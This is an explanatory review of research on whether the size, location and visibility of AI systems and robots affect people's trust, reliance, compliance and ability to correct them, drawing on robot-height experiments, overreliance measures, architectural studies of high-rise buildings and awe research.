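# Whether the size and visibility of an AI system shapes how people trust, relate to and oversee it

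## What does it mean to call an AI system large or small, near or remote, visible or hidden?

People may use an artificial intelligence (AI) system through a speaker that fits in a palm or a robot taller than they are. The computing may happen inside that device or in a building full of servers in another country. These differences may affect how much people trust a system, how they relate to it and how well they oversee it. The everyday words for them (large, near, hidden and their opposites) each have several meanings that are easy to confuse.

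A common view is that people judge AI systems more clearly when the systems are small, nearby and open to inspection. In the strongest version of this argument, someone who works with a modest machine on their desk sees it fail, learns where it is unreliable, and can investigate the cause or unplug it. By the same argument, users of a vast system in a distant building cannot observe it this way, so they rely on its reputation and apparent power and defer to it. If they do notice an error, they cannot switch the system off.

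Research on automation lends this some support. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See observed that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, and that it guides people when a machine is too complex to understand fully. If size and distance make a system harder to observe, its users must rely on trust. That condition matters because Lee and See were writing about complexity, and a complex machine can be small and close.

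The rival claim is that small, friendly systems lower people's guard. People may be wary of a hall of servers but see no obvious reason to be wary of a small device with a warm voice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argued that human-like language affects how competent and trustworthy users think a system is, and that a frictionless interface can lead them to think checking is unnecessary. Lee and See reported that people accept software more readily when its manner resembles their own, with dominant users preferring firm instructions and submissive users preferring suggestions. These findings concern manner rather than size, so they support the rival claim only to the extent that small systems are also the friendly ones.

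Lee and See recount two accidents that are hard to reconcile with any simple version of the first claim, because both crews had the automation aboard with them and still did not intervene. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

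### Five properties that share the word "size"

The size of the physical object is the property people meet first: the phone, the toy, the robot, the cabinet of servers.

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts in the long calculation that turns text into further text. Small models have a few billion parameters or fewer, while the largest have hundreds of billions or more. Each word of an answer requires arithmetic on many of these parameters, so larger models need more memory and computing power. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines small models as those compact enough to run on personal devices and large ones as those that need a data centre. This boundary moves as devices improve. Users never see parameters, so a model's size can affect their judgement only through things they notice, such as its speed, fluency,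 fame or a label on the screen.

The size of an AI system can also refer to the size and reach of the organisation behind it. In *What Users Think of Generative AI*, Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026) analysed 17,012 app-store reviews of six AI applications and found that some reviewers of DeepSeek worried about its Chinese origin and the privacy of their data. They present this as an exploratory observation. All six applications run on ordinary phones, so the device is unlikely to explain the worry.

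Where the computing happens is a fourth property. A local system runs on hardware that the user or the user's organisation controls, while a remote system runs on a provider's computers, which the user reaches over a network. The distinction depends on control rather than distance, so a hospital's own server in another town is local to the hospital, and a provider's data centre across the street is remote. The same developer's model can run in either place. For example, DeepSeek has released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. A person who does so still uses a Chinese company's model but does not have to send questions to its servers.

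The last property is legibility, which is how far a person can see that a system is at work, what it is doing and why. Owning the hardware does not make a system legible. The model is a file of several billion numbers, and storing it on one's own disk does not make it any easier to tell why it produced a particular answer.

A phone assistant shows how these come apart. A parent asks the phone how much of a medicine a child may take. The phone weighs perhaps 200 grams, and its own chip may do no more than recognise the wake-up phrase and record the question. The question then goes to a data centre, where a model far too large for the phone composes the answer, under the control of a company that may serve people in many countries. The reply comes back within seconds in a familiar voice. Nothing need tell the parent that the question ever left the kitchen. (Many toys and companion devices work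 in the same way.)

Suppose the parent now switches off the network and asks the same question of a small open-weight model stored on the phone. The phone is the same and the voice may be too, but the model is smaller and runs locally. Legibility has hardly changed. Showing on the screen which leaflet the dose came from would make either system, local or remote, more legible.

The parent relies on perceived scale, which is how large and powerful a system seems to the person using it, whatever its real size. Perceived scale may depend on the size of the phone, the fame of the company or the fluency of the answer. An experimenter who compares "a phone" with "a supercomputer" changes several of the five properties at once, and cannot tell which of them affected the participants.

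### Trust, reliance, attachment and correction

The terms for possible effects on people also need defining. Trust is a person's belief that a system will do what they need. Lee and See call it an attitude and tie it to situations of uncertainty and vulnerability, since a person with nothing at stake has no need to trust. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, and overreliance is doing so when the output is wrong. Compliance is doing what a machine asks when one is free to refuse, as when a visitor follows a robot down a corridor.

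Attachment is an emotional bond with a system that makes its loss or alteration painful. Dependence is finding it hard to do without a system, for emotional or practical reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of using the machine in place of one's own judgement. Either can occur without the other. An accountant who could no longer close the books without an AI tool, but checks all its figures, depends on the tool without overrelying on it.

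Correction means noticing a system's error and overriding, changing or stopping the system. Oversight is the wider work of watching and correcting a system, whether by users, providers or public bodies.

Some researchers use "reliance" more narrowly. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) follows a convention from the study of alarms, in which "compliance" means agreeing with an alarm when it sounds, "reliance" means agreeing that all is well when it stays silent, and "dependence" covers both. Patton's "dependence" is therefore close to what most research on AI advice calls "reliance".

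### Why a trust questionnaire does not measure correction

Most of the outcomes above are things people do, while questionnaires record what people report. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily the two are confused. (XAI is explainable AI, the effort to make the workings of AI systems understandable.) It compares two experiments, both presented as measuring trust. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and "trust" was the share of cases in which they followed the machine's judgment. In the other, people studied an algorithm for university admissions, and "trust" was a score on a survey scale. Showing participants the inner workings of the admissions algorithm improved their understanding but did not change their trust score. Because the two experiments measured different things, their results are not evidence that openness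 sometimes raises trust and sometimes does not.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both people's trust in a machine and their use of it, and found that the correlation across people was, on average, quite low. When experimenters made a machine more reliable, ratings of trust rose twice as fast as use. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave participants an aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The groups never differed in the trust they reported, but their use of the aid tracked its reliability. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics in AI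 systems, but still relied on them heavily.

*Transparent systems, opaque results*, however, reports correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 between participants' rated trust in an aid and their readiness to follow it, in two groups totalling 42 people. These correlations are strong by the standards of psychology, but squaring them shows that trust accounted for only about 35% and 45% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who followed the aid more also manoeuvred more safely, so it was worth following, and the correlation doesn't show whether those who trusted it would have noticed if it made a mistake.

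Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 participants watch trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rate them with the most widely used trust questionnaire. The answers fell into two groups, one for trust and one for distrust, although the questionnaire's designers meant it to give a single score. A single score may therefore fail to show that a person both values a system and suspects it, which may be the frame of mind in which people check it.

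An example shows what a trust score leaves out. Two people use a system that makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, of 80 | 78 | 74 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 20 | 17 | 6 |
| Overreliance (wrong ones followed ÷ wrong ones given) | 17 ÷ 20 = 85% | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% |
| Good advice rejected (right ones rejected ÷ right ones given) | 2 ÷ 80 = 2.5% | 6 ÷ 80 = 7.5% |

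Both might give the same rating to the statement "I trust this system." If every question has only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right one, A is correct 81 times (78 + 3) and B 88 times (74 + 14). The system alone would have been correct 80 times, so A's checking added one correct answer.

B's caution catches 11 more errors but also rejects four more good recommendations. B's approach is better unless rejecting a good recommendation does more than 2.75 times as much harm as accepting a bad one (11 ÷ 4), which is the case in some work. For example, a nurse who ignores a true alarm may do far more harm than one who responds to a false one.

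Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call this way of counting the traditional view and point out that it ignores what the person would have decided alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) counts overreliance only when someone who had the right answer gives it up for wrong advice. Suppose A had noted an answer before seeing each of the 20 wrong recommendations, and 11 of those first answers were right. If A gave up eight of those 11 for the wrong advice, the rate of overreliance would be 73%. The other nine cases don't count because A's first answer was already wrong. This rate is 12 points lower than the traditional one for the same behaviour, so rates of overreliance shouldn't be compared between studies without checking how each team counted.

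Many judgements are matters of degree, and for these researchers use the weight of advice, a measure that Scharowski and colleagues trace to earlier work on how people take advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone guesses that a city has 1.0 million inhabitants, sees the system's estimate of 1.4 million, and settles on 1.1 million. The weight given to the advice is (1.1 − 1.0) ÷ (1.4 − 1.0) = 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, so the person moved a quarter of the way toward the system's estimate. A weight of 0 means the person didn't change their guess, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice fully. The formula doesn't take the city's true population into account, so a weight of 0.25 is too low if the population is 1.4 million and too high if it is 1.0 million.

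Measures of overreliance come closer than questionnaires to showing how people correct an AI system, but they cover only the smallest form of correction, rejecting one bad recommendation. They do not cover changing the system or shutting it down. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom studied people's ability to contest or alter the help an AI system gives.

### What experiments, surveys and history can show

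Laboratory experiments are the best way to find causes. If researchers randomly assign participants to a large or a small robot, a difference in behaviour beyond what chance would produce comes from the robot. The weakness of these experiments is that they differ from ordinary life. Of the 22 experimental papers on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or paid online workers, about seven used a simulated AI system, and most looked at one-off encounters. A crowd worker who sorts bird photographs for a few minutes has little reason to worry about mistakes and no time to become attached to the system.

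Surveys reach people who use real systems for their own purposes. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Those who said they understood how language models work gave ChatGPT an average trust rating of 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.35 among the rest, a barely significant difference (p = .049). This fits the idea that understanding makes people more careful, but it fits equally well with careful people being more likely to learn how the models work. The survey did not test whether the sceptical students caught more errors. App-store reviews, such as those Hossain and colleagues collected, are more spontaneous but come only from people moved to write one. The software used to sort those reviews by theme also produced classifications that matched human readers' poorly on abstract topics such as trust and privacy.

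Historical comparison can follow whole populations for decades and take in laws, habits and institutions that can't be reproduced in a laboratory. But technologies that shrink or move into the home usually also become cheaper, more reliable and more familiar, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that incidents involving overreliance had grown in number as AI spread. Accident records like these also rarely include errors that users caught in time.

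## Do people defer more to a machine that looks or sounds bigger?

Experimenters can change the size of a machine's body more easily than the reach of the company behind it, and several teams have built or bought robots in two or three sizes to see how people respond. Many of these teams start from research on human height. Vriend, Herschberg and van Vugt varied how tall a person appeared and found that participants saw taller people as more leader-like, especially when the person was a man. Taller men had this advantage because participants saw them as more dominant, healthier and more intelligent.

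*The Media Equation*, by Reeves and Nass, gives a reason to expect the same with machines. It argues that people automatically apply social rules to computers and screens, even when they think doing so is unreasonable. In one of the book's experiments, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did, just as people are politer about someone to that person's face. If the human response to height carries over too, people should do more of what a tall machine asks.

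The rival mechanism is that people like small machines, which seem harmless or endearing, and so feel at ease with them and go along with them. The two mechanisms would have opposite effects on compliance, but both can operate at once, since a person may find a tall robot impressive and still not want it close by. If an experiment finds that size makes no difference, it could be that neither mechanism is at work or that they cancel out. To tell which, the experimenter also has to ask whether the tall machine seems more competent and the small one more pleasant to be with.

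### The same request from a short robot and a tall one

In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) varied the height of a service table on wheels. They built it from stackable modules, so one extra module raised it from 95 cm to 132 cm without changing its colour, shape or material. Forty-four students each met one version, 22 to a group, and the researchers balanced the groups for gender, agreeableness and negative attitudes to robots.

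Each student sat in an armchair and spent about 10 minutes on a colour-naming task, which the researcher presented as the main experiment. The researcher then said the experiment was over and left, supposedly to arrange the student's course credit. The robot rolled in, stopped 110 cm from the student and held out a tablet with an invitation to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. The student could stop after every 25 questions. The robot did not speak, and a researcher watched through a camera and steered it with a games controller. Because the students believed they had finished and were free to refuse, the number of questions they answered is a measure of compliance.

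| | Short robot | Tall robot | Authority through size predicts | Liking through smallness predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up the tablet | 17 of 22 | 15 of 22 | more with the tall robot | more with the short robot |
| Questions answered, on average | 132.9 | 80.6 | more with the tall robot | more with the short robot |
| Discomfort, from 1 to 9 | 1.87 | 2.74 | no clear prediction | less with the short robot |
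| Warmth, from 1 to 9 | 3.64 | 3.73 | no clear prediction | more with the short robot |
| Competence, from 1 to 9 | 5.37 | 5.55 | more with the tall robot | no clear prediction |

Students who met the short robot answered 65% more questions, but they were not clearly more likely to pick up the tablet. Height seems to have affected how long students kept going rather than whether they helped. The statistical test covers all 44 students, so the averages presumably count those who did not pick up the tablet as having answered no questions. If so, the students who did pick it up answered an average of about 172 questions for the short robot and 118 for the tall one. By the time they were answering questions, they were holding the tablet and the robot had backed away a little, so an awkward reach is unlikely to explain the gap.

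Students did not rate the tall robot as noticeably more competent, which counts against the idea that size gives a robot authority. The ratings only partly support the idea that people like a smaller robot more. Students felt less discomfort with the short robot but did not find it warmer, which suggests that they were more at ease rather than charmed. The interviews give more support to liking, since 14 of the 22 students who met the short robot described it positively, compared with eight of the 22 who met the tall one. Students said they helped because they liked to help or were curious, and none attributed their help to anything about the robot. Reeves and Nass would expect this because they hold that people are unaware of their social responses to machines, but it also means that interviews can do little to test their theory.

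The statistical evidence is weak. Faber and colleagues report p = 0.05 for the number of questions, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in 20 if height had no effect. Recalculating from their test statistics gives about 0.052 for the questions and 0.055 for discomfort, both just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 22 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. Small experiments that only just reach the threshold also tend to overestimate effects. The result is a good reason to doubt that height gives a machine authority, but it is too weak to show that people defer more to short machines.

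### When height supports a human leader

The main evidence that size confers authority comes from telepresence robots, which have a screen showing the face of a remote person who drives the robot and talks through it. Rae, Takayama and Mutlu (2013) tested whether the robot's height affects how people treat that person in *The influence of height in robot-mediated communication*. Rae (2015) describes the experiment in detail in *How Telepresence Robots Shape Communication*.

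In one experiment, 40 adults each worked with a woman who joined remotely through a robot and was secretly working with the researchers. The robot's screen reached either 104 cm or 143.5 cm, and participants adjusted their chairs so that their eyes were 119 cm from the floor, which put the top of the screen either below or above eye level. The experimenter named either the woman or the participant as team leader. Each pair had to rank nine items by their usefulness after a bus crash in the desert. The researchers generated the woman's ranking so that it differed from the participant's by a consistent amount, then gave the pair 12 minutes to agree on a joint ranking. They measured how much she had persuaded the participant by how close the joint ranking came to hers.

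When the woman was the leader, the joint ranking differed from hers by an average of 4.8 points if she used the tall robot and 9.6 if she used the short one (p = 0.014). When the participant was the leader, height made no detectable difference (p = 0.76). In a second task, the pair took turns proposing how to split an imaginary $100, and neither height nor leadership affected the participants' offers or their willingness to accept an unfair one. But participants spoke less with the tall robot (59% of the time) than with the short one (66%), whoever was the leader.

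The short robot therefore made its user less persuasive when she was supposed to be leading, but the tall robot did not make her more persuasive in general. Faber and colleagues cite the study as evidence that taller robots increase compliance with their operators, a broader claim than Rae's finding. Each of the four combinations of height and role had only about 10 participants, and persuasion varied widely among those who met a leader on the short robot, so a few stubborn people could account for much of the difference.

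The two experiments may also measure different things. Rae's participants were deciding whether to defer to a woman they could see and hear, with the robot standing in for her body, so their habits of responding to people's height could apply to her. Faber's students saw only a table and some text on a tablet. Someone who defers to a human leader appearing on a tall robot may not defer to a tall robot that doesn't represent anyone.

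Both teams suggest that a short robot may remind people of a child, but they use the idea to explain opposite results. Rae proposes that people may take an authoritative stance towards a speaker the height of a child and so resist persuasion. Faber and colleagues propose that people may see a short robot as vulnerable and so help it, though they say that nothing in their data shows this. Because the idea is used to explain both more and less compliance, it needs independent support. Guidi, Bracci and colleagues (2024) provide a little support in *Not all sizes matter*. They found that a robot's size, combined with the proportions of its parts, affected the age people attributed to it but not the mental abilities they thought it had.

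### Working beside a larger machine

In factories, people mostly work beside a robot rather than answer its requests. For *Does size matter?* (2024), Gervasi, Capponi and colleagues recruited 32 people who had never worked with a collaborative robot, one designed to share a workspace with people. Each person assembled either a simple mechanical part or a more complicated tile cutter with help from a robot arm hung above the bench. The study used two arms that looked alike apart from their size. The small one weighs 11.2 kg and reaches half a metre, and the large one weighs 33.5 kg and reaches 1.3 metres. Everyone worked with both arms at two speeds and completed each combination of arm and speed twice.

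Participants rated the large arm as safer (p = 0.012) and more trustworthy (p = 0.016), and many said it moved more steadily. They also felt less in control when working with it (p = 0.036). If that pattern is real, it matters for oversight, because people would trust a machine more while feeling less able to direct it. Practice increased the feeling of control with both arms, but there was no evidence that it narrowed the gap between them (p = 0.40). Gervasi and colleagues nonetheless conclude that practice made up for the loss of control.

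These results also need caution because the researchers asked seven questions about the quality of the interaction, which made it more likely that at least one difference would appear by chance. A standard correction for seven tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007, and none of the effects of size on those ratings meets it. Participants also said they had mostly watched the gripper, which was identical on the two arms. The experiment did not include unexpected movements by the robot, so it cannot show whether people would have been slower to stop the larger arm.

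In *Impact of Collaborative Robots on Human Trust, Anxiety, and Workload*, Montini and Rocco (2024) found that the size of a robot arm had no significant effect on people's trust, anxiety or mental workload. Their 29 participants worked with the arm to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of size. However, the way the person and the robot shared the work did affect how demanding the task felt. Designers might therefore change people's experience of such a robot more by altering how it takes turns than by altering its size.

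### Threat, comfort and eye level

The large arm's good safety ratings are surprising, since a heavier machine can do more harm. Earlier studies of industrial robots, as Gervasi and colleagues summarise them, had mixed results. In 1990, Rahimi and Karwowski found that the speed operators chose as safe depended on the robot's size, and concluded that larger robots seem to move more dangerously. A year later, Karwowski and colleagues staged an accident in which a robot struck a mannequin, and found that workers felt safer near the larger of two arms. People may expect a large industrial machine to be solidly built but also expect a blow from it to hurt more.

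People's reactions to mobile robots also depend on what they are asked to do or report. In *Effect of the Size Factor on Psychological Threat of a Mobile Robot*, Hiroi and Ito (2009) had a robot 0.6, 1.2 or 1.8 metres tall approach a participant. According to Gervasi and colleagues, Hiroi and Ito's 2008 work found that people tended to keep further away from larger robots but were least anxious around the medium-height one. Distance is therefore not a simple measure of fear, since people may give a large robot more room merely because it takes up more space.

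People seem to prefer talking with a robot that is slightly below their eye level. In *Effect of Robot Height on Comfortableness of Spoken Dialog*, Hiroi, Nakayama and colleagues (2012) built a robot with continuously adjustable height and had 18 people talk with it. Participants were most comfortable when the robot was below their eye level. According to Faber and colleagues, Hiroi and Ito reached a similar result in 2016, and Joosse and colleagues found in 2021 that people felt safer and more comfortable with shorter robots.

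This suggests that people respond to whether a robot rises above their eyes, rather than to its height in centimetres. Rae set the two screen heights to put the woman's face below or above the participant's eye level. Faber's short table was probably below the eyes of a student in an armchair, and the tall one above them. If eye level is the dividing line, these experiments provide little evidence about phones, smart speakers and laptops, which nearly always sit below it.

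People can feel safer near a robot without acting differently around it. In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) programmed a four-legged robot to trot with its legs extended and its arm raised, or to crawl with its legs bent and its arm tucked in. Twenty-one people each met it 32 times, either head-on in a corridor or at a crossing. They rated the crouching robot as safer, but the researchers found no corresponding difference in how the encounters unfolded. The robot's gait changed along with its height, so the ratings may reflect how it moved as much as its size.

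Bulk doesn't always suggest strength, either. Yoscovich, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) showed 20 people pictures of two humanlike robots of equal height, one of them 1.84 times as wide as the other. The wider robot had an average trust score of 51%, compared with 75% for the slimmer one. The researchers had in mind evidence that patients trust overweight doctors less, and participants may have applied the same prejudice to the robots. Participants had no advice to follow or reject, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that people trust larger machines more.

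### Images, titles and claims of power

Most people use AI systems on a screen, where a designer can change a speaker's apparent size without building anything. In *The Influence of Size in Augmented Reality Telepresence Avatars* (Walker, Szafir and Rae, 2019), participants wore a headset that added a computer-generated figure to their view of the room. The figure copied a distant person's movements and appeared either life-sized or small. As in the telepresence experiment, there were 40 participants, and either the participant or the distant person acted as leader. The life-sized figures had significantly more influence, and the small ones received significantly less attention.

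The difference in attention suggests a third possibility, that people are less influenced by a small figure simply because they look at it less, whether or not they find it authoritative or likeable. An AI assistant in a small corner window might lose influence in the same way, and its users might also miss more of its mistakes. But the figure in the headset represented a person, so, as in Rae's experiment, people may have been responding to the size of a human being.

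Words can also make a machine seem more or less powerful. In a review of earlier research, Rae notes that people changed their attitudes and behaviour when experimenters described an opponent as a human rather than a computer, or a robot as autonomous rather than remotely controlled. However, Faber and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Saunderson and Nejat that people followed a robot's requests more readily when experimenters presented it as a peer than as an authority figure. Similarly, in Rae's desert task, naming the distant woman as leader did not by itself make her more persuasive.

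Presenting a robot as a supervisor implies that it has the right to give instructions, whereas presenting an AI system as very large or advanced implies that it knows more. People may resent the first idea and accept the second. An office worker might ignore a chatbot that orders her to take a break but still copy its answer about tax law without checking it. The experiment on peers and authority figures concerns rank, so it does not show how people respond to a system presented as more knowledgeable.

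None of these robots or avatars was a language model, whose size users can judge only indirectly. An experimenter could isolate the effect of a stated size by giving everyone the same answers from the same model, some of them wrong, and telling half the participants that the model has 3 billion parameters and the other half that it has 3 trillion. The experimenter would then count how many wrong answers each group accepted and how many it corrected.

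Such a test would need many more people than the robot experiments had. Suppose people accept 30% of wrong answers from the "small" model and 40% from the "large" one. If each person judged one wrong answer, the experimenter would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving each person several wrong answers would reduce that number, but people who catch one error may become more suspicious of the other answers.

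A label of this kind also carries some real information, unlike the height of a table. Larger models often outperform smaller ones from the same family, so a person who relies more on the model labelled large may be making a sensible guess about its accuracy. That extra reliance would become harmful if people stopped checking answers they could easily have checked.

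## Do large buildings change how people behave, and does this carry over to machines?

People cannot stand beside an AI model and see its size, as they can with a building. Architects have long argued that a building's size affects how people behave around it, and researchers have tested some of their claims. The claims most relevant to AI are about whether people in a large place notice that something is wrong and do anything about it.

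### What architects mean by human scale

A building or street has human scale when its dimensions suit the body, pace and senses of someone on foot. In *Cities for People* (2010), the Danish architect Jan Gehl notes that people walk at about 5 km/h, slowly enough to take in doorways, shop windows and faces. A street designed for drivers at 60 km/h needs large, simple shapes, which look blank to a pedestrian. Gehl also writes that people can recognise an acquaintance at 50 to 70 metres, read a facial expression at about 25 metres, and hold an ordinary conversation at up to about seven metres.

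Christopher Alexander and his colleagues turned similar reasoning into a rule. Their handbook *A Pattern Language* (1977) advises cities to keep most buildings to four storeys and never to house people higher than that. They argue that residents on the lower floors can make out people in the street, call to them and go down to join them, but that residents higher up lose these connections. They also claim that living high up harms mental health.

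The choice of four storeys as the limit seems to be a judgement about how much trouble people will take to stay in touch with the street, since eyesight alone would allow a higher limit. At three metres a storey, someone at an eighth-storey window is about 22 metres above the pavement, which by Gehl's figures is just close enough to read the face of a person directly below. Gehl himself thinks contact with the street is lost above the fifth floor.

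In *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961), Jane Jacobs argued that shopkeepers, residents and passers-by keep a street safe by watching it and being willing to step in. She once watched from her window as a man tried to make a small girl go with him. Before Jacobs had decided whether to go down, the butcher's wife, a locksmith, a fruit seller and several others had come out to watch him. He turned out to be the girl's father. The false alarm did little harm, and the neighbours would have come out in the same way if he had been a kidnapper.

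Her argument depends on a street being busy and open to view. She defended dense city districts but objected to the corridors and lifts of high-rise public housing, because people used them like streets although only those inside could see what happened there.

### Who steps in when something goes wrong

The architect Oscar Newman made these ideas testable. In *Defensible Space* (1972), he argued that residents guard a space when they can see it and feel that it belongs to them, and that large buildings weaken both conditions. Three families who share a staircase know who lives there, but residents of a tower that houses hundreds can't tell a neighbour from an intruder, so they don't challenge intruders.

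Newman's best-known evidence comes from two public housing projects on opposite sides of a street in Brooklyn. Brownsville had buildings of three to six storeys, while most residents of Van Dyke lived in 14-storey slabs. The two had similar numbers of people per acre and, according to Newman, similar tenants. Housing police records for 1969 showed about 50% more incidents at Van Dyke and nearly four times as many robberies, although its population was about a fifth larger.

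Critics objected that Newman attributed the effects of poverty and management to building design. Besides height, two projects can differ in how the landlord chooses tenants, how many teenagers live there and how quickly broken locks get repaired. Towers where wealthy people live often have little crime, but their residents can pay a doorman to keep watch. Newman's later work gave more weight to the tenants' incomes and family circumstances.

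Both sides have used Pruitt-Igoe, a St Louis project of 33 eleven-storey buildings that the authorities began to demolish in 1972. Newman noticed that landings shared by two families were well kept, while corridors shared by 20 families and lobbies shared by 150 were in ruins. This comparison answers part of the objection, because all these spaces had the same poor tenants and the same landlord. But a lobby that 150 families use also wears out faster, whoever feels responsible for it. Katharine Bristol, in *The Pruitt-Igoe Myth* (1991), blamed the project's decline largely on public policy and money. The housing authority had to pay for maintenance out of rental income, which fell as tenants left.

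For *Defensible Space Undefended* (1981), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied an inner-city housing project whose design largely met Newman's criteria. Crime was still common, and residents who could see it often did nothing. They feared revenge and doubted that the police would help, and many of their neighbours were strangers from other ethnic groups. Merry concluded that design can allow people to intervene but cannot make them do it.

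Robert Gifford's review *The Consequences of Living in High-Rise Buildings* (2007) gives Newman some support. Gifford concluded that social relations in high-rises tend to be more impersonal, that residents help one another less, and that crime and fear of crime are greater. He said these findings depend on many factors, including residents' income, the quality of the neighbourhood and whether people chose to live there. Families do not usually move into towers at random, so this research cannot fully separate the effect of height from the reasons people live there.

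This work supports a weaker claim than Newman's. People are more likely to step in when they can see a problem, regard the place as partly theirs and expect that stepping in will work. A large building can make each of these less likely, but poverty, a bad landlord or a hostile neighbour can do the same in a small building.

### Monumental size and slowed movement

Some buildings are large because their builders wanted to impress or intimidate. Joye and Dewitte (2016), in *Up speeds you down*, give the example of Albert Speer's Reich Chancellery in Berlin, with its enormous hallways and slippery marble floors. They proposed that very tall buildings inspire awe and that awe brings a brief physical "freezing", as in an animal that has just noticed a threat.

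They tested this with pictures. In two pilot studies, students saw a computer-drawn building of either 100 storeys or three, which appeared either close or farther away. One group of 113 rated their feelings. Another group of 98 clicked 23 small buttons on the screen as fast as they could while part of the building remained visible behind the buttons. The researchers then repeated both tests online, using mostly photographs of real buildings. In the online clicking test, people looked at each building for 15 seconds and then clicked buttons on a plain white screen.

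| Measure | Pictures | Tall building | Low building | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awe, from 1 to 7 | Drawn, close by | 3.64 | 2.88 | 0.088 |
| Awe, from 1 to 7 | Mostly photographs | 4.35 | 3.69 | 0.024 |
| Feeling small, from 1 to 7 | Mostly photographs | 4.09 | 4.14 | 0.887 |
| Milliseconds per click | Drawn, close by | 850 | 765 | 0.031 |
| Milliseconds per click | Drawn, farther off | 786 | 799 | 0.631 |
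| Milliseconds per click | Mostly photographs | 1,055 | 969 | 0.024 |

Tall buildings slowed people's clicks by about 10%, and the result appeared in both clicking experiments. It is less certain that the buildings did this by inspiring awe. In the online clicking test, people who had seen tall buildings reported no more awe than those who had seen low ones. Joye and Dewitte suggest that this was because they asked participants how they felt after the clicking, rather than how they had felt while looking at the buildings. That is plausible, but it leaves the experiment without direct evidence for the awe explanation.

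The evidence for a threat response is also mixed. People who saw the tall buildings felt more trapped and more inclined to escape, and their bodies felt stiffer, but neither test of emotions found clearly more fear of tall buildings than of low ones. The thesis *Investigating positive and threat-based awe in natural and built environments* used a video of architecture chosen to inspire a threatening kind of awe, but most participants found the experience positive. The 100 participants felt smaller after videos of awe-inspiring architecture than after a control video, whereas the photographs of tall and low buildings had not differed in how small they made people feel.

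Distraction could also explain the slower clicks, since someone who has just seen a skyscraper may still be thinking about it. Joye and Dewitte argue against this because people who felt more frozen clicked more slowly, but a distracted person might also report feeling frozen. They tentatively suggest that monumental buildings may have discouraged people from acting against the rulers who built them, but a delay of 86 milliseconds per click is weak evidence for that. Participants saw only pictures, briefly and while alone, and the researchers expect the effect to fade for people who pass tall buildings every day.

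### Awe and the small self

Awe could also affect oversight by making people feel that they and their concerns matter less, which psychologists call the "small self". In *Awe, the Small Self, and Prosocial Behavior*, Piff, Dietze and colleagues (2015) reported five studies, with 2,078 people in total, in which awe was associated with more generous and ethical behaviour.

In the best-known of the five studies, 90 students spent one minute looking up at either a grove of eucalyptus trees more than 60 metres tall or a tall campus building beside it. An experimenter then spilled 11 pens, pretending it was an accident. Students who had looked at the trees picked up an average of 7.70 pens, compared with 7.02 for those who had looked at the building (p = 0.037). They also asked for less money when told to imagine being paid for taking part: $3.57, compared with $5.74 for the building group.

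The building was the control condition, and it inspired little awe. In a separate group of 49 people, awe scored 2.42 out of 7 for the building and 5.40 for the trees. Piff and colleagues chose the building because it looked much like others on campus, and they conclude that size alone does not produce awe. Trees and buildings also differ in other ways, so the experiment does not show what an unusually tall building would have done.

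Another of the studies gives stronger evidence that something need not be large to make people feel small. Some participants watched a video of drops of coloured water falling into a bowl of milk, filmed at 5,000 frames a second. It made people feel small almost as much as a video of tornadoes and volcanoes did. Those who watched the drops chose to share points equally with a stranger in 5.91 of nine decisions on average, compared with 3.87 among people who had watched someone build a countertop.

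These effects may not be reliable. Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues (2026), in *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects*, tried to build on earlier findings about awe but could not reproduce them. Their first three studies used videos, writing tasks and virtual reality, and measured helpfulness with a questionnaire about people's general habits. A four-minute video might not change those answers even if it made people kinder for an hour. They then repeated one of Piff's experiments using the original researchers' materials, with 188 participants instead of the original 75. Participants wrote about a memory of awe, a memory of pride or an ordinary event, and then said how they would act in situations such as receiving too much change. The writing task produced plenty of awe but did not reproduce the reported effect on ethical choices.

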